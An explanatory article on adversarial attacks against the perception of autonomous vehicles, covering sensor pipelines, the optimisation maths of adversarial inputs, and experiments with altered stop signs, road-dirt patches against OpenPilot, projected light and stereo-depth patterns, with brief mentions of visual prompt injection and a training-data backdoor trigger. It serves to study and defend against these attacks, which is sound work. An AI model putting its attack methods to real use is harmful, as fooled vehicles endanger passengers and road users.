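# Adversarial attacks on the perception of connected and autonomous vehicles, and the role of generative AI

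## How automated vehicles perceive the road and where an attacker can interfere

Connected and autonomous vehicles are road vehicles that use software for some or all of the driving and exchange radio messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment. Many times a second, the software builds a description of the surroundings from camera images, laser and radar measurements and, in some vehicles, those messages. An adversarial attack on perception is a deliberate change to one of these inputs that makes the description wrong. For example, the description may omit a stop sign or include a pedestrian where the road is empty. The attacker does not need to touch the car; in some experiments, a printed pattern beside the road was enough. It is harder to know how often such attacks would work in real traffic, and most of the evidence on this is indirect.

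Attacks on vehicle perception have become a more practical concern because driverless cars now carry the public in large numbers. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what Waymo, an American robotaxi company, learned over that distance. Companies also now use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sensor data or driving paths, both in the vehicles and in the tools for building and testing them.

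### One approach to a stop sign

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the work that comes before planning into four stages: sensing, data processing, perception and inference, and the output of a structured list of objects. At the sensing stage, a car 80 metres from a stop sign records camera images in which the sign covers a small cluster of pixels. Its LiDAR returns some points from the plate, and its radar may return an echo from the metal. At the data processing stage, software filters these measurements and aligns them in time and space.

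The next step is detection, in which a perception model, which turns sensor data into objects, signs, lanes and distances, marks a region of the image, labels it as a stop sign and attaches a confidence score. Tracking links that detection to detections in earlier and later frames, so the system keeps track of the sign if the model misses it once, and an error in a single frame usually has no effect. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, for instance whether a van on the crossing road will enter the junction. Planning chooses a trajectory, a series of timed positions that here ends at the stop line. Control converts the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands.

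Stopping distance determines which perception errors matter. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second. Ignoring processing delay, it needs about 32 metres to stop with comfortable braking of 3 m/s² (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration) and about 14 metres with hard braking of 7 m/s². If an attack hides a stop sign from 80 metres down to 40 and then fails, a passenger would notice no difference. If it fails at 20 metres, the car brakes hard. To make the car run the sign, the attack has to hide it from 80 metres down to roughly 14. That takes nearly five seconds, or about 47 frames at ten frames a second, and a few correct detections in that time may be enough for the tracker to register the sign.

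### What the sensors and the radio contribute

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, but not distance, which software has to infer. LiDAR (light detection and ranging) emits laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional point cloud, and it works in darkness as well as daylight. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, angle and relative velocity. It works in rain and fog, but its spatial resolution is coarser than that of LiDAR or a camera. Many cars also use ultrasonic sensors to measure distances when parking. Waymo (2026) describes the LiDAR and radar in its sixth-generation driving system as compensating when conditions limit a camera's view.

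Combining sensors protects against some attacks better than others. If a camera-based model reports a pedestrian on an empty road, LiDAR measurements of the same spot contradict it. But if someone alters the face of a stop sign, the sensors don't conflict, because LiDAR and radar still detect a plate on a pole and only the camera can make out the colour and lettering. A detailed map can partly make up for this. Waymo uses its maps as an additional input, so a permanent sign is still on the map when the camera-based model misses it, but a temporary stop sign, which Waymo itself gives as an example of something its computer must handle in real time, is not.

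Makers differ widely in how much they duplicate sensors. Gupta and Passerone list Tesla's current hardware with eight to eleven exterior cameras and no LiDAR, and Waymo's with 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars, but they call all such counts indicative. It also matters when the software combines the sensor data. Early fusion merges raw data, and mid-level fusion merges the features that models extract from it. Gupta and Passerone note that in both designs a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into the shared representation before anything checks it. Late fusion keeps a separate decision for each sensor, which makes cross-checking easier but may lose some of the benefit of joint reasoning.

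V2X ("vehicle to everything") adds radio messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. A typical message carries the sender's position, speed and heading, and roadside units can broadcast the state of a traffic light. In collaborative perception, vehicles also share sensor data or detections. On the approach to the stop sign, for example, another car could report the van hidden behind a building. These messages are useful because the receiving car often cannot measure what they describe, but this also makes false messages hard to reject. A digital signature can establish who sent a message, but not whether its content is true.

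### Who drives, and how the software fits together

SAE International, a standards body, grades automation from level 0 to level 5 in its standard J3016. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, where the car may steer and brake but a human must supervise throughout. Automated driving starts at level 3, where the system drives without supervision within set conditions and a human takes over on request. Level 4 doesn't need that human within the set conditions, and level 5 removes the limits on conditions. Waymo describes its service as level 4. The British company Wayve plans to supply both driver assistance and automated driving. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, its software will reach consumers' cars from 2027 under driver supervision, alongside robotaxi trials with Uber. The distinction affects what an attack can do, because an attentive driver who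 notices a stop sign can brake when a driver-assistance system does not, while a robotaxi has nobody ready to brake.

The stages from detection to control describe a modular system, whose separate components exchange results that an engineer can inspect. An end-to-end system uses a single model to map sensor data directly to a trajectory or to control commands. NVIDIA (2026) argues that separating perception from planning can limit a system in new or unusual situations. Waymo objects that a pure end-to-end model risks failures that nobody can explain. If an attack makes a modular car run a stop sign, investigators can look for the sign in the object list, but an end-to-end car may leave them only the trajectory. Several current systems combine the two designs by training the whole chain together while still outputting objects and lanes as intermediate results.

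### What counts as an adversarial input

An adversarial input is deliberately designed to make a model give a wrong output. Attackers usually use computation to find a pattern that causes the error (the next section explains how), and the pattern may look harmless to a person.

Ordinary errors arise without such a search. Glare or a branch can make a model miss the same stop sign, and Gupta and Passerone treat weather, light and obstruction as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, not as attacks themselves. The two kinds of failure may look identical in a single frame, but their statistics differ. A company can estimate the rate of ordinary errors by driving many miles, whereas an adversarial pattern may work repeatedly on every car that runs the same model, at a place the attacker chooses. A long record of safe miles is therefore weak evidence about adversarial inputs, even though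 it is good evidence about ordinary errors.

Jamming floods a sensor or radio channel until it delivers no usable data. Software can often detect this loss and slow the car. During an adversarial attack, the sensor keeps working and its data look plausible, so nothing prompts the software to slow the car.

Conventional hacking exploits a flaw in the car's computers or a stolen credential to run commands on them. An adversarial input arrives through the car's view of the road, a channel the designers meant to be open, and no single faulty line of code explains its effect. Some attacks combine the two. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes studies in which malware enters the car by conventional means and then adds an adversarial pattern to the camera image.

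### The attacker's choices

Attacks on perception have different goals. A hiding attack keeps a model from detecting a real object or sign, and the likely harm is a collision. An appearing attack makes the model detect an object or sign that is not there, which is more likely to make the car brake suddenly or stay stopped. Other attacks alter what the model reports about a real one, such as the number on a speed limit sign or the distance to the car ahead. Attackers can also use inputs that slow the perception software until its results come too late.

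Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and either queries the target and observes its responses, or computes the attack on a different model and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Researchers call cases of partial knowledge grey-box. Outsiders attacking production cars usually face the black-box case, but open models make the distinction less clear. In its product summary *LLM Info* (2026), NVIDIA reports more than 600,000 downloads of its open driving models, which developers can compress into smaller models for cars. Experiments would have to establish, for each pair of models, whether an attack computed on the open original transfers to the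 compressed version.

Finally the attacker needs access to some input. The examples in the table come from studies that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise.

| Access | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digital file | Data that the sensor has already recorded | Malware alters the camera image, and the model reports objects that do not exist |
| Roadside object | Something within the sensors' view | A pattern disguised as an advertisement on a truck makes the car behind miss the truck or misjudge its distance |
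| Sensor signal | Light or radio waves that reach a sensor | A laser aimed at a camera changes the colour that the model assigns to a traffic light |
| Network message | Data that vehicles share | A false contribution to collaborative perception adds or removes an object for the receiving car |
| Training data | Examples from which a model learns | A model learns to steer off course when a trigger appears on a billboard |

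Gupta and Passerone rate the capability an attacker needs as low for a printed adversarial patch (a localized pattern that misleads a model), medium for laser attacks on LiDAR, and medium to high for attacks on radar. Changing a file inside the car gives the attacker the finest control over the input, but the attacker must first break in, and simpler kinds of sabotage may then be possible too.

### Four roles for generative AI

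Some automated driving systems already include generative models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The slower model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, it can prompt a change of route when a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane. Both components feed a decoder that generates trajectories. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive alone. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, which also output trajectories. Each trajectory has 64 positions over 6.4 seconds and comes with a written explanation of the manoeuvre. NVIDIA reports road tests of an early version with a delay of 99 milliseconds,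 during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. It describes the open models as teachers for smaller onboard ones, but also offers a complete driving product, the Alpamayo Stack, with reasoning AI in the vehicle. Wayve (2026) describes its AI Driver as end-to-end and independent of high-definition maps, and plans to use it in a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo from late 2026. That source does not specify the form of the model's output. A model that interprets the meaning of a scene may also respond to writing in it. This could allow visual prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the scene that a vision-language model treats as an instruction.

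Attackers can use generative models to make adversarial patterns less noticeable. Patterns from a plain numerical search often look like coloured noise, which a passer-by may notice. A generative model trained on ordinary images can restrict the search to patterns that pass for dirt, graffiti or advertising. Gupta and Passerone describe one method with this aim, AdvRoad, which produces posters that resemble a road surface and make camera-based detectors report objects where there are none. Vehicle testers can use the same methods to create the realistic attacks they need.

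Companies most openly advertise generative AI as a way to create test scenes. They use world models, which are generative models that predict or simulate how a driving scene unfolds. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and uses it to produce matching camera and LiDAR data that engineers adjust through text prompts, road layouts or driving inputs. *GAIA-2* (2025) presents a Wayve model that generates video for several cameras at once in British, American and German settings. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that its successor, GAIA-3, has twice the parameters and can generate safety-critical variations of a scene. NVIDIA has a comparable model, OmniDreams, for tests in which the scene responds to the car. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, but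 no adversarial sign or patch. To test an adversarial sign or patch, the generator would have to reproduce the fine visual detail on which the attack depends, and a scene that looks realistic to a person may lack that detail. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford HAI issue brief, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

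As a defence, a generative model can attempt purification, which means removing an adversarial pattern from an input before another model classifies it. Waymo instead describes a validation layer in the car that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and that draws on "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Waymo calls this layer independent, but in its 2025 account the model that generates the trajectories also supplies signals for validating them. If a hiding attack removes a temporary stop sign from the data on which both rely, the layer may also approve a trajectory that crosses the junction without stopping. How well the layer protects against attacks on perception therefore depends on what separate information it receives, which Waymo has not described in detail.

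### What each kind of evidence can show

Reports of attacks usually give an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. The rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as a trial. A hiding attack that succeeds in 80 per cent of frames would still leave about nine detections in the 47 frames of the approach above, and the car might well stop every time. The same attack could therefore have a success rate of zero if each approach were counted as one trial.

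Experiments on stored images are the cheapest and easiest to repeat. They can show that a particular model has a weakness and how large it is, but they don't involve a moving vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call an attack system-level only if it manipulates the vehicle's environment to make the vehicle as a whole violate its requirements. Of 50 papers they read for their taxonomy, 21 qualified. They excluded papers that tested only on a dataset, used cameras on manually driven cars, attacked sensor hardware without involving a learned model, or reported no failure of the vehicle. Their database search ended in January 2024, so the taxonomy captures little of the work on driving systems that use vision-language models.

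Researchers can simulate the vehicle when a test lacks a real one. In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle's decisions change what it senses next, so a late detection leads to late braking and perhaps a crash, without putting anyone at risk. A replayed recording doesn't respond to the vehicle's decisions. However, the simulation's results hold only for the simulated car and cameras, and researchers often have to use open driving software instead of a manufacturer's.

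Tests on a model vehicle use real light, printing and lenses, but the vehicle moves slowly and its braking distances differ from those of a full-sized car. Tests on cars sold to the public avoid this problem and measure system-level effects, which are changes in what the whole vehicle displays or does. However, they tend to cover few cars and software versions, an update can overturn the findings, and outsiders seldom learn which component failed.

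Public roads provide the most realistic test conditions, but researchers have the least control over them. Crash reports and fleet mileage records show what happened, but rarely whether someone had manipulated the input to the vehicle's perception system beforehand. If such records contain no confirmed attacks, it may be because nobody tried, the attempts failed, or investigators attributed the outcome to ordinary error.

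## What the mathematics of adversarial inputs shows

Researchers can express the search for an input that misleads a given model as an optimisation problem. This lets them find out whether such an input exists, and whether a computer can find it, without road records.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

A neural network computes its output from an input and from parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer, and training changes the parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as:

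maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the original input, such as the pixel values of an image of a stop sign, and y is its correct label. The model's parameters are θ, the attacker's change to the pixels is δ, and L is the loss. The permitted set S contains all the changes the attacker may make. In theoretical work, S often contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε, so that a person would notice little or nothing.

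An attacker who wants a particular wrong label y′, such as a speed limit sign, maximises the model's score for that label instead:

maximise log P(y′ | x + δ) over all δ in S

P is the probability that the model assigns to y′. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They reversed the problem by searching for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. The problem needs a small adjustment for detectors because they output many scores per image. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) describes a hiding attack that searches for changes that push all of a detector's outputs towards zero.

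In a white-box attack, the attacker can calculate the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Projected gradient descent takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has left the permitted set S back to its edge, and repeats. Mądry's group ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five small images, and the final losses for each image clustered closely. The search is therefore dependable in practice, although Mądry and colleagues concede that following gradients could miss a much more damaging input. A failed search therefore does not prove a model safe. Proving that requires certified robustness, a proof that no change within S alters the output.

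### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained why such small changes can have such large effects. The argument starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, the classifier takes four pixels with brightness from 0 to 1 and reports a stop sign whenever the total is above zero. To lower the total, an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01 darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones.

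| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.02 |

The original score is 1.20 − 0.40 + 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.70. The attack lowers it by 0.06 to 0.64, and the classifier still labels the image a stop sign. To push the score below zero, the attacker would have to change every pixel by about 0.12, a change that a person could easily see.

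In general, the score falls by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, n is 10,000. With much smaller weights of 0.02 and the same original score of 0.70, a change of 0.01 per pixel lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2.0, so the detector no longer recognizes the sign. Even one brightness level per pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image, about 0.004, would be enough. Each pixel changes no more than before, but there are 2,500 times as many pixels, and every change lowers the score.

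Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift this score by only about 0.02. Szegedy's group found that random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left a classifier right about half the time. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as strong reduced the accuracy of the models they targeted to zero. This is why a model can cope with rain and sensor noise and still fail against a deliberate pattern.

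Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. That is a large change, but the images have only 784 pixels and are nearly black and white, so people can still read them. For a colour photograph, changing the pixel values by about the smallest step the file can store was enough to change the label a deep network gave it.

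Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow's group therefore expected one step along the sign of the gradient, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL), to work on them too, and it made one deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of digits. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this near-linearity as the generally accepted explanation for adversarial inputs. The explanation is probably incomplete, since Mądry's group later found adversarial changes that pointed partly against the gradient. The searches find adversarial inputs whether or not the explanation is right.

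Goodfellow's group also tested the idea that a generative model might resist attack because it learns what real data look like. Their model, a type of Boltzmann machine, misclassified 97.5 per cent of the altered digits. It was tiny by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence of how a current vision-language model would fare, but it shows that generative training alone does not protect a model from attack.

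### Why a printed pattern needs more

The attacks so far assume that the attacker controls every pixel that reaches the model. An attacker who prints a pattern controls only the paper, and the camera records it at a constantly changing size, angle and brightness. The image of a stop sign becomes nearly six times as wide as a car approaches from 80 to 14 metres, the distances used earlier for a car at 50 km/h.

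Lu's group measured how much this matters for patterns optimised on a single image. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Of their three search methods, one held up best at 0.5 metres, where 32 per cent of the images that had defeated the detector as digital files no longer did so. At 1.5 metres that share rose to 86 per cent, compared with 82 and 93 per cent for the other two methods. Lu's group concluded that a car would misread such a sign only over a small range of distances, and asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

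Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave a method for doing so, which they call expectation over transformation. It scores a candidate pattern x′ by its average effect over many simulated views:

maximise E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))] over x′, with t drawn from T

Each t turns the pattern into a camera image under particular conditions, such as a given distance, angle and light level. T is the distribution of views that the attacker expects, and E is the average over it. The function d measures how different the altered and original objects look in the same view, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises that difference. In practice, the software draws a few random views at each step, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern.

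With this method, Athalye's group altered 1,000 photographs so that a standard classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4 per cent of simulated views on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in ten. These trials used single photographs, and the classifier did not have to locate the object in a street scene.

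Athalye and colleagues note that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, and that covering a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change. The method also optimises an average, which is a further difficulty when the target is a car. A pattern that hides a sign in 90 per cent of frames between 80 and 14 metres could fail throughout one stretch of six or seven metres. At ten frames a second, the tracker would then get about five detections in a row, possibly enough to register the sign.

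Detectors must find an object before they label it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu's group argued that an adversarial pattern must therefore also still work when the box that the detector draws shifts slightly. Later researchers included those boxes in the average, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. *ShapeShifter* (2018) reports drive-by tests in which printed signs did mislead a research detector.

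### Limits on colour and area

A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and an attacker can alter a sign but not the sky behind it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built both limits into the optimisation. In slightly simplified notation, they solve:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[L(θ, xᵢ + aᵢ(M·δ), y′)] over δ

M is a mask with ones where the attacker may change the object and zeros elsewhere. The first term keeps the change small. The last term is the average loss over images xᵢ of the object under different conditions, and aᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to match each image. The loss is measured against the wrong label y′, so reducing it pushes the model towards that label. The images include both real photographs and synthetic variations, because Eykholt and colleagues expected simulation alone to miss some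 physical effects.

The non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together the differences between a colour in the pattern and each colour the printer can produce, then adds up these products for all the colours in the pattern. A colour that the printer can reproduce exactly adds nothing to the score, because one of its differences is zero. Athalye's group dealt with the same problem by treating colour error as one more random transformation.

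An attack confined to a small part of the image can still be strong if the attacker may make visible changes. In the 10,000-pixel example, a patch covering 2 per cent of the image has 200 pixels. If each changes by 0.5, the score falls by 0.5 × 0.02 × 200 = 2.0, the same as when every pixel changed by 0.01. An adversarial patch works this way, changing a small share of the pixels by a large amount, but the camera must be able to resolve it from far enough away.

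### Why attacks transfer, and why theory cannot say how often

The calculations above need the model's gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks. But an attack computed on a substitute, called a surrogate model, can still transfer to the target. Goodfellow's group explained that this happens because the direction of a change matters more than its exact size, and because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to end up with similar weights.

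Whether an attack on the 10,000-pixel classifier also works on a second classifier depends on how similar the two are. If the second has weights of the same size and the same original score of 0.70, but its weights match the first classifier's in being positive or negative at only 60 per cent of pixels, the attack computed on the first helps at 6,000 pixels and hurts at 4,000. The second score then falls by 0.4 to 0.30, and the classifier still detects the road sign. With a 70 per cent match, the score falls by 0.8 to −0.10, and the classifier no longer detects it. An attacker who doesn't know how closely the weights match can improve the odds by making a larger change, since doubling ε would have been enough at 60 per cent.

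Measurements on real models are consistent with this. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) compared models' decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a model's label changes. For two networks trained on digits, an average change of size 1.64 reached the first network's boundary. The second network's boundary was only 0.63 further away, even though that network's training had included adversarial examples. The attacks used changes of size 5, more than enough to cross both boundaries.

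How well attacks transfer from one model to another varies a great deal. Szegedy's group compared two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training had penalised large weights. Attacks computed on the one with the stronger penalty made the other misclassify 87.1 per cent of images. In the opposite direction the error rate was 11.7 per cent, barely above the target's 10 per cent on unaltered training images. Part of the gap is probably because the attacks in the successful direction changed the images more.

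*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares surrogates by how closely their gradients align with the target's. The closer the alignment, the more similar the attacks on the two models. But calculating the alignment requires the target's gradients, and an attack's success also depends on how sensitive the target is. No general theorem can guarantee transfer. Tramèr and colleagues proved that attacks transfer for certain simple models and data, but they also constructed a set of digit images for which attacks failed to transfer between two kinds of model.

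In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) tested a case that favours the attacker. Their surrogate and 100 target models had the same design, data and training method, and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Whether an attack transferred depended far more on the original image than on which of 100 alterations they made to it. They concluded that an outsider cannot practically predict whether a given adversarial input will work on a given target. However, their search kept each altered image close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and a large visible patch may push an image further past it. Katzir and Elovici also argue that attackers will avoid a method that might fail. This is more convincing for espionage than for a poster beside a road, where failure may have few consequences. Only measurements can show how often attacks transfer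 to cars on sale.

### From one image to a moving car

All these formulas score a model's output for individual images, but a car acts on a sequence of them. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an end-to-end driving system in terms of such a sequence. At each moment t, the system A turns the sensor data xₜ into steering, throttle and brake commands. The attack alters the camera part of xₜ at some or all moments and succeeds if the resulting series of commands disrupts safe driving.

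Expectation over transformation fixes the distribution of views in advance. On the road, however, the car's own commands change what the camera records next, so the actual distribution of views depends on whether the attack is working. One early detection may make the car brake, which gives it more frames to detect the sign again. In an attack on steering, a small error can instead move the car to a position where the next error is larger. Sahu and colleagues report that driving scores fell by up to 99 per cent in closed-loop simulation, so errors in camera data can build up, at least in the two research systems they tested.

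An attacker could in principle optimise a pattern to work throughout a vehicle's approach to a junction. That would require a good model of the entire vehicle, including its tracker, map and other sensors, which outsiders rarely have for a production car. The mathematics shows that adversarial inputs exist and that a computer can search for them, but experiments are needed to find out whether a moving vehicle acts on them.

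## Experiments on camera, prediction and planning models

Early experiments on adversarial inputs tested single models on photographs and video. Later experiments attacked complete driving systems in simulation, where the result depends as much on the vehicle's design as on the model that makes the error.

### Altered stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on road signs. They used their masked optimisation, described in the previous section, to design black and white stickers that would make a classifier give a real stop sign a wrong label chosen in advance. The classifier gave that label in 100 per cent of photographs taken in a laboratory and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. In one stationary laboratory test the label was "Speed Limit 45", according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. The group also printed full-size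 posters to lay over a sign, which let the optimisation use the whole face instead of a few areas.

The attack targeted a research classifier for road signs. The classifier did not have to find the sign in a street scene, and no driving system acted on its output. The 84.8 per cent is a proportion of individual frames rather than of whole approaches to the sign, so it doesn't show whether a car would have missed the sign.

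Lu's group soon replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Researchers then attacked detectors directly, as in the ShapeShifter tests mentioned earlier. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed patch on a car's bonnet that kept the YOLOv3 detector from finding the car. The sticker experiment showed that a printed pattern can keep working as distance and angle change, but attackers had to compute new patterns for detectors, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. A later section covers whether such signs mislead cars on sale.

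*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out two other drawbacks of altering objects. Attackers have to modify every object they want the model to misread, and people can see the changes. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, but this requires access to the car. Other researchers have altered the road surface, the light falling on a sign, or the patterns from which software estimates depth.

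### Patches on the road surface

Lane centring is a driver-assistance function in which a camera model locates the lane lines and a controller steers the car to stay between them. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) misled the model with printed patches that look like dirt on the road. They optimised the dirt pattern so that the model would misplace the lane and the controller would steer by that wrong position. They targeted OpenPilot, open-source software that runs on a dashcam-like device and steers an ordinary car. They cite a magazine comparison that put its performance close to that of Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise.

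A project summary, *SecureNN*, reports that the attack succeeds more than 97.5 per cent of the time in under one second. The summary doesn't define a trial, but the time limit implies a short stretch of driving rather than a single frame. To test the consequences, Sato's group ran the driving software in simulation and fed recorded attack data into a real vehicle. They report a collision rate of 100 per cent in different scenarios, including tests with automatic emergency braking.

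So little time is enough because a car can leave its lane before the driver reacts. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. At 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, a heading error of about two degrees uses up that margin in one second. Many drivers need at least that long to notice a problem and correct the steering. Emergency braking detects obstacles ahead, so it may react only when the car is already pointing at one.

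OpenPilot found the lane by camera alone, with no second sensor to check the false lane lines against. The attackers also had the advantage of knowing the model's internals. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' taxonomy lists four papers whose attacks worked without that knowledge, and the OpenPilot paper is not among them. One of the four used misleading painted lines to make an end-to-end model turn the wrong way at junctions and bends. In another experiment they summarise, the car steered towards a printed patch beside the road. Object tracking helps little against such attacks, because they disturb the steering without hiding or adding an object.

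### Light and shadow on signs

Attackers can use light to change how a sign looks without touching it. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h speed limit sign, causing a classifier to read it as 80 km/h. If a car obeyed the false limit, its hard-braking distance would grow from about 5 metres to 35. A car whose map stores the legal limit could at least detect the mismatch.

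Other researchers have studied shadows on signs. The attacker faces the same kind of problem as with a printed pattern, but can make far fewer changes to the sign. A shadow can only darken what it covers, so the search adjusts the shadow's shape and position instead of choosing a value for every pixel. But a shadow looks so ordinary that a passer-by has no reason to report it.

Two further methods make the pattern hard for people to see. GhostStripe uses light-emitting diodes to produce stripes that appear in the camera image but are invisible to the human eye. It exploits the way a camera reads out its sensor, which the next section covers. Retroreflective patches are inconspicuous by day and mislead sign recognition at night, when the car's headlights illuminate them.

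Attackers can also display a complete picture. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers projected images of people and traffic signs onto roads and other flat surfaces to make cars respond to them as if they were real. The model identifies what the picture shows but mistakes it for a solid object. As explained earlier, LiDAR can reveal that a projected pedestrian isn't real, but it can't detect a change to the face of a real sign.

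Gupta and Passerone's survey shows that each of these attacks is possible but gives no success rates. The attacks that use light also depend on conditions that the attacker doesn't control. Reflected sunlight needs a clear sky, and a projection is harder to see in daylight. But a projected image may be gone before an investigator arrives, while a sticker stays on the sign until somebody removes it.

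### Patterns that mislead depth estimates

Some vehicles estimate distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras mounted side by side. Software looks for the same point in both images and measures its disparity, the number of pixels by which it shifts from one image to the other. The distance is then:

Z = f × B / d

Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the spacing between the cameras and d the disparity. With invented values of 1,000 pixels for f and 0.3 metres for B, the rear of a van with a disparity of 20 pixels is 15 metres away.

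The hard part is finding the matching point. Suppose the rear of the van has stripes that repeat every five pixels in the image. A small area of the left image then matches the right image equally well at disparities of 15, 20 and 25 pixels, which correspond to distances of 20, 15 and 12 metres. If the van is 15 metres away and the software picks the wrong match, it places the surface five metres too far away or three metres too close. Driving closer doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the disparity and the width of the stripes in the image grow in proportion.

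The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announces an experiment based on this weakness. Researchers from Florida and two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An automated vehicle's perception system then placed part of the patterned vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The group found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and reports that a small, well-placed pattern can trigger it. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The team will present the full study at a security conference in November 2026. The announcement doesn't give success rates, distances or speeds.

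*DepthVanish* (2025) suggests that simple repetition isn't always enough. Repeated textures that mislead depth models in digital images performed poorly as physical patches until their arrangement was changed. One likely reason is that the edges of a patch match at only one disparity, which helps the software choose the correct one. The Florida result may differ because of the systems tested, or because it is easier to make a surface look closer than further away, but the announcement doesn't contain enough detail to tell.

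*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes an attack that searches over kinds of visual pattern instead of individual pixel values. Its tests used KITTI, a dataset of recorded road scenes, then CARLA, an open driving simulator, and finally a vehicle with industrial-grade stereo cameras. In low light, the attack caused a clearly wrong disparity in more than 40% of pixels, while the share for attacks that optimised individual pixels stayed close to zero. This fits the previous section's argument that fine detail is the first thing an attacker loses between the computer and the camera.

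In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) accounted for both viewpoints during optimisation by rendering the altered object as each camera would see it. Their "merging attack" blends the object into its background, which makes it a hiding attack on any system that finds obstacles by their depth.

If an attack makes an obstacle seem closer than it is, the car brakes unnecessarily, which mainly endangers the traffic behind. If the obstacle seems farther away, the car brakes late. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. If an obstacle is 15 metres away but the software estimates 20, it calculates a margin of six metres when the real margin is one. LiDAR and radar measure distance directly, so these attacks matter most for vehicles that rely on cameras.

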